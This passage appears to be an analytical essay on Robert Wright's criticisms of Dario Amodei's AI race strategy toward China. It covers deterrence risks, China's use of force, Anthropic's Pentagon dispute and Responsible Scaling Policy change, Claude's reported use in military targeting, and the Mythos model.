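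In a 2026 conversation with Rozenshtein, Wright used this argument against Amodei. He said the end of the race would be unstable if both governments believed superintelligence would bring total dominance, even if it would not. He also said that *Superintelligence Strategy* did not highlight the risk of a pre-emptive strike, though its abstract mentions strikes on data centres. The disagreement is over whether the threat of such strikes prevents war or makes it more likely.

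*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up, but that deterrence also risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security, which Anthropic and its rivals all want, could therefore make war more likely.

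Labenz told Wright about a war game he had joined in Berkeley in November 2024, set during a rapid AI takeoff in 2027. In the game, the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were relatively benign. A single game is weak evidence, since the players bring their own assumptions, but it shows that people who take the scenario seriously can end up in a simulated war without a rogue AI.

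History gives some reason to expect restraint from China. Governments have bombed other countries' nuclear programmes, but usually when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The United States did not attack China's programme in the 1960s. A Chinese strike on American data centres would risk nuclear war, and copies of the AI might survive elsewhere, so stealing the model would be safer. China therefore seems much more likely to try espionage and covert sabotage than missiles, unless its leaders believe that their nuclear deterrent is about to stop working.

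China's leaders may not yet believe that an AI takeoff is coming. Labenz said Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why TSMC was still standing if Beijing shared American AI leaders' expectations. Mowshowitz's answer was that the Chinese government did not yet really believe in a takeoff. Wright replied that it had only begun to absorb the idea. American officials are now making the idea harder to miss. The Commerce Department's export control office announced its November rule as a limit on access to "American Super Intelligence Technology" (BIS, 2026).

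Wright's argument would apply equally if China were ahead. If America stopped racing while China continued, America might become the country with a reason to strike first. The argument is therefore a stronger case for an agreement that binds both countries than for American restraint alone.

Even if nobody attacks, Wright doubts that China would trust a generous offer from a country that had spent years antagonising it. The political scientist James Fearon described a related problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two countries may both prefer a deal to a war and still fight, because the one that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Amodei's coalition would have an extreme form of this problem, because China would have to give up competing and would then have no way to make the coalition keep its word.

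West Germany and Japan, which Amodei could cite as precedents, became prosperous American allies after 1945, but they had been defeated and occupied, so they had little choice about trusting the winner. China's leaders are more likely to think of the Soviet Union, whose collapse Xi Jinping has treated as a warning to his own party. An "eternal 1991" is close to the outcome they most want to prevent. The coalition could make its offer more credible by sharing medical and economic benefits before China gave anything up, but that would weaken the pressure on China to accept.

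Wright sees the contest between the United States and China as a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look offensive to the other, which responds in kind. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he said this pattern contributed to the First World War. The security dilemma describes two countries well if both mainly want to be safe, but if one wants to dominate, the other's restraint may encourage it.

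### China's aims and its use of force

Many supporters of an AI race assume that a victorious China would impose its system on other countries. Wright said in 2024 and again in 2026 that there was no evidence for this. He thinks China wants trading partners and votes in international institutions, and will do business with any kind of government. American sanctions push autocracies together, which makes them look like an ideological bloc. He also thinks Americans are projecting, since their own government tries to remake other countries.

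In February 2026, Wright wrote in Nonzero that China had last attacked another sovereign country in 1979, when its troops spent about a month in Vietnam. He listed American attacks since then on Grenada, Panama, Serbia, Iraq, Iran and Venezuela that he considers violations of the UN Charter. He asked whether a visitor from another planet would really conclude that China was the more dangerous country to entrust with world dominance.

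The claim about 1979 is wrong. China and Vietnam kept fighting along their border for most of the 1980s, and in 1984 Chinese troops captured hills that Vietnam held. In March 1988 the Chinese navy fought Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands, killing 64 Vietnamese and taking the reef. Wright might call that a territorial dispute, since both countries claim the Spratlys, but the 1984 fighting is harder to dismiss. In 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died.

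China has also used a lot of pressure short of war. It fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and again in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit. It took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes confronted Philippine sailors at Second Thomas Shoal, one of whom lost a thumb. Wright admits that China is sometimes belligerent in its region, but says that after the invasion of Venezuela, Beijing will laugh at American complaints about Philippine boats. That may be so, but American hypocrisy does not make the pressure on the Philippines weaker evidence about China.

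With these corrections, the comparison still favours China, which has done nothing since 1979 on the scale of the American invasion of Iraq. But for much of that time China was too weak to fight far from home, and several of its neighbours had American protection. Wright's standard also leaves out Taiwan. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, and most governments, including the American one, do not recognise it as a state. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would therefore not break the record Wright credits China with, even if it started the war he most fears.

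The American record supports Wright in a way he does not mention. The United States went to war in Serbia and Iraq after the Soviet collapse, when no rival was strong enough to stop it. If a lack of rivals makes countries readier to use force, a permanent lead for the democracies would be dangerous even if their governments were better than China's.

Scholars disagree about whether China exports its form of government. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), argues that Beijing mainly wants to protect Communist Party rule at home, and that its behaviour helps other autocrats but is not an attempt to convert democracies. Julia Bader, in *China, Autocratic Patron?* (2015), compared autocracies' ties with China between 1993 and 2008 and found little sign that diplomatic visits, aid or arms sales kept their rulers in power, though exports to China did seem to help. Beijing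 has also worked with the successors of friendly governments that fell, as in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024.

Elizabeth Economy took the other side in *Exporting the China Model* (2020), her testimony to a US congressional commission. She argued that China was spreading parts of its system by training foreign officials and supplying surveillance and censorship technology. Xi told his party in 2017 that China offered "a new option" to other countries, but said later that year that it would not export its model. The party has since helped fund a leadership school in Tanzania for the ruling parties of six African countries. In 2023 Axios reported that Chinese instructors there were teaching that the ruling party should stand above the government and the courts.

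Wright therefore has good grounds to doubt that China wants to force its system on independent countries, but there is evidence that it promotes parts of that system to interested governments. Taiwan is different. China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, then in 2020 imposed a security law under which the authorities have jailed opposition politicians. People in Taiwan have good reason to expect similar treatment.

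Beijing would give clearer evidence of wider ambitions if it began to demand political changes in return for loans, or sent troops to save a friendly autocrat. Even that would not show how it would behave with superintelligence and no rival. Amodei's fear also does not depend on China wanting to spread its political system. In 2020 China restricted imports from Australia after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. A much stronger China could punish critics abroad far more severely, even if it wanted only to protect the party's rule at home.

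## Wright on Anthropic's military work and safety commitments

Wright thinks the entente strategy is a better guide to Anthropic's behaviour than the company's reputation for caution. He first used it that way in November 2024. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* reported that on 7 November Anthropic joined Palantir, a Silicon Valley defence contractor, and Amazon Web Services to supply AI to American intelligence services. Wright grew up in a military family and says he respects the military. He thought only that nobody who had read *Machines of Loving Grace* should have been surprised by the deal.

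The explanation fits, but money and competition are a simpler one and may have been reason enough for Anthropic. Meta had dropped its own ban on military use three days before, and OpenAI made a similar move within weeks. Amodei's ideas are more useful for explaining what military work he refused, which became public in early 2026.

### The standoff with the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract awarded in 2025, according to Platformer. The contract ruled out using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th.

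The next day Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The administration also said it would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

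Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

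### "Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need"

Wright finished this essay on Friday 27 or Saturday 28 February. He describes Friday evening's events and says an attack on Iran could come "any day now", and the bombing began on Saturday. By then Amodei was a hero to civil libertarians, opponents of Trump, much of the AI safety community and many people who dislike American militarism. Wright wrote mainly to warn this last group.

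Wright said that Amodei deserved "great credit" for standing up to government bullying and that his motives seemed earnest. Wright was rooting for Anthropic and feared what might follow if the bullying became a precedent. But he thought Amodei's admirers believed three myths: that Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons, that he was anti-militarist, and that his commitment to AI safety was unyielding.

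Wright quotes Amodei's January 2026 essay, which grants that autonomous weapons "have legitimate uses in defending democracy". He correctly says that Amodei objected to them because the technology was still too unreliable and might endanger civilians and American troops. Amodei wrote in his public statement of 26 February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

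Wright is less convincing when he suggests that Amodei's exception may have been unnecessary. A Pentagon official had said that the department's own rules already kept human judgement in the decision to kill. Wright wrote that this was apparently "not a crazy claim", and cited an expert who pointed to Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite this internal policy, and a contract allowing all lawful uses would then allow whatever the new version did. Wright also writes that Amodei wanted to add the guarantees, but according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, the original contract already contained them and Hegseth wanted them removed.

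The essay says little about surveillance, where Amodei's case was stronger. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A promise by the Pentagon to obey the law would therefore not have prevented it from using AI to combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Wright relies most on the entente strategy when he denies that Amodei is anti-militarist. He places Amodei close to neoconservatives and liberal interventionists, and suspects that Amodei's fear of authoritarianism makes him comfortable with attacks on authoritarian countries well beyond China. His example is Venezuela, where American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Claude played some part in the operation, and afterwards someone at Anthropic asked someone at Palantir about it. Journalist Max Read's *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon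 tells us* relays an anonymous claim that the question implied disapproval and that the alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Some people concluded that Anthropic had objected to the raid, but Wright replied that the company had made clear it was only curious.

Amodei's February statement supports Wright on the facts. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations and that such decisions belong to the government. But the second point also gives a different reason for his silence. He may have thought the raid was wrong and still believed that a supplier had no right to veto it.

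The exceptions are better evidence for Wright's reading. The one on surveillance protects only Americans, and neither limits which countries the United States may attack. These terms in Amodei's contract largely match his aim of keeping democracies stronger than autocracies without letting them come to resemble autocracies at home.

Wright could have accepted "all lawful uses" if the companies had insisted that "lawful" meant compliance with international as well as national law. None of them raised the question, and Wright hoped Amodei would use his new stature to do so. Such a clause could have mattered far more than Amodei's exceptions, because the UN Charter forbids attacks on other countries except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But somebody would have to decide whether a given war was legal, and Wright does not say who. The administration defended the Venezuela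 raid as lawful. If Anthropic decided instead, it would face a stronger form of the complaint in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, that an "unaccountable Amodei" was restricting a military that answers to an elected president.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Wright doubts Amodei's commitment to safety because of a change Anthropic announced the same week. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the pledge and that governments would eventually require something like it. In February 2026, Anthropic told Time magazine that it had dropped the pledge. Wright writes that the company "will now release models without being confident of their safety".

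The revised policy is weaker than the old one, but Anthropic still promises to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will also delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Wright is right that Anthropic gave up its old commitment under pressure. His summary goes slightly too far, because the new policy allows, but does not require, a release without such confidence. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld a model that it considered too dangerous for general use.

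Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is the "But China!" argument applied to American companies instead of China. Because Anthropic promises to delay only when it is ahead, it also has a safety reason to want a lead, much like the one Labenz described when he defended racing as a way to gain time for alignment.

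Wright also suspected that the timing and placement of the news were clever public relations. Anthropic gave the story to Time as an exclusive, which made newspapers less likely to feature it, and the news came out as the Pentagon fight was peaking. He thought pride in Amodei's stand would help calm employees who disliked the new policy. This is speculation, and Hegseth, not Anthropic, set the deadline that brought the fight to its peak. But the company could have waited a week if it had wanted more attention.

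Some of Wright's readers thought he had picked the wrong target. One commented under the essay that Amodei could easily have said China would build these things anyway, but "showed spine instead". The reader added that movements fail when their members keep finding each other impure, and asked critics to imagine a superintelligence under Hegseth's control. Another asked whether it would be more productive to praise a good action by someone you usually disagree with.

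They have a point that an executive who gets the same criticism whether he resists or gives in has less reason to resist. But Wright praised the action, and he was right to warn opponents of American wars that Amodei's exceptions would not prevent one. The thought of Hegseth with a superintelligence is also awkward for Amodei, whose strategy would give a coalition of democracies overwhelming military power. Hegseth runs the strongest military such a coalition could have.

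### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that military officials were using Claude for advice on targets hours after Trump blacklisted Anthropic. Claude was part of Maven, targeting software that Palantir operates for the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

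On the first day an air strike hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 100 girls. A preliminary investigation found that the strike was American. In NonZero Newsletter's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, published on 6 March, Wright thought it "fairly likely" that Claude had helped to select the school. The reports he cites do not establish that, and the school could have come from an existing target list or a human analyst. In late April he wrote more cautiously that Palantir's software had processed a list that "seems to have included" the school.

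Wright's main argument does not depend on what happened at the school. Someone presumably reviewed and approved Maven's list, so the strikes were not fully autonomous and Amodei's exception would not have stopped them. Wright considered the whole war illegal and thought anyone who made money by assisting it had "a lot to answer for". He blamed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis of Google, and Elon Musk of xAI about as much as he blamed Amodei.

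Wright was harsher about Amodei's reasoning. In the February statement, Amodei had written of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Wright replied that if Amodei really believed the American military was devoted to existential threats, he was too naive to run a big AI company. But Amodei had not said this about the military. A person can think the United States needs powerful AI for its defence and still think many of its wars are mistakes. Amodei's difficulty is that a supplier cannot sell the government AI for only the necessary wars unless the contract specifies them.

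### Mythos and the paper on recursive self-improvement

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser and could usually build tools to exploit them. The company gave access to firms that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Some people suspected that the claims about Mythos were marketing. Wright (2026), in *The future arrived this week*, answered that Google also had access and would be unlikely to want to admit that a competitor's model was far ahead of its own.

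Wright thought Mythos showed why no country can govern AI alone, since China might soon have a model that hacks equally well. He noted that the commentator Noah Smith had passed on a question about why Washington had not used the model to hack China before the announcement. People in Beijing were presumably asking the same thing, and a government that thinks it may already be under attack can mistake an accident for an attack.

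Later that month, in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, Wright (2026) challenged Jordan Schneider, host of the China Talk podcast. Schneider had said that dialogue would never stop countries from hacking each other, and that the problem was unlike a pandemic, which threatens everyone. Wright thought it was very like a pandemic. Terrorists or criminals might obtain a self-copying hacker that wrecked power grids and banks in many countries. A government might also mistake a computer failure for an attack and retaliate.

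Schneider is surely right that spying will continue, but governments can act on both of Wright's dangers without ending it first. The two countries could help each other catch criminals, and the warning channel they planned in November is meant for accidents. Limiting the cyberweapons themselves would be much harder. Wright's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Richard Nixon agreed to restrict missile defences because they could make nuclear war more likely. Large radars and interceptor sites were visible to satellites, but a government can hide a hacking model on ordinary servers. Wright concedes that stability will be harder to keep than it was in Nixon's day, partly because it is often unclear who launched a cyberattack.

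Supporters of an American lead drew the opposite lesson. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, argued in the Financial Times that American cybersecurity now depended on staying as far ahead of China as possible. Mythos is a good argument for their view. Anthropic built such a model first and chose not to sell it widely, which gave companies time to start repairing their software. Wright answers that a longer lead would also give China more reason to attack before it was too late.

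In June Wright returned to Anthropic's readiness to slow down. He complained that the company was only now proposing to study a pause in its paper on recursive self-improvement, but he also praised the paper. On The Cognitive Revolution he called it a great benefit, said many people at Anthropic clearly took the challenge seriously, and criticised the New York Times for not giving the paper a full article. He guessed that employees had pressed for the discussion of a slowdown and that Amodei was less keen because it did not fit his China policy.

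He had no direct evidence for this, and Amodei had already said at Davos in January that a slower race would be better for the world but was unrealistic given geopolitics. Amodei seems to doubt whether a slowdown is possible more than whether it is desirable. That makes the lack of earlier study harder to excuse, since someone who thinks China is the obstacle has strong reason to work out what agreement might remove it. Labenz shared some of Wright's frustration. He found people at Anthropic fatalistic about recursive self-improvement and wished they could imagine a different path.

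### Wright's view of Amodei's motives

Wright told Rozenshtein in June 2026 that he gives Amodei credit for believing what he says about China, unlike those in Silicon Valley who just find the argument convenient. He had been blunter about Altman in January, writing in NonZero Newsletter's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* that he doubted Altman had much of an ideology. His example was advertising in AI products, which Altman called "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, less than two years before OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT.

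Amodei's conduct mostly supports Wright's judgement. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, and put the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The $200 million Pentagon contract was only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's roughly $10 billion revenue in 2025, but the blacklisting also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Support for export controls is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese military.

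In the January piece, Wright said he would trust Hassabis with the planet's future before Amodei or Altman. Hassabis had just said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other developer joined, and he had long wanted an international laboratory for the final steps towards human-level AI. Wright admitted that a pause was easy to endorse when nobody expected one, but he thought international cooperation was central to Hassabis's outlook, while Western dominance over China was central to Amodei's. Wright did not mention a statement Hassabis co-signed in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Google statement said democracies should lead in AI development, which is much closer to Amodei's position than Wright's contrast suggests.
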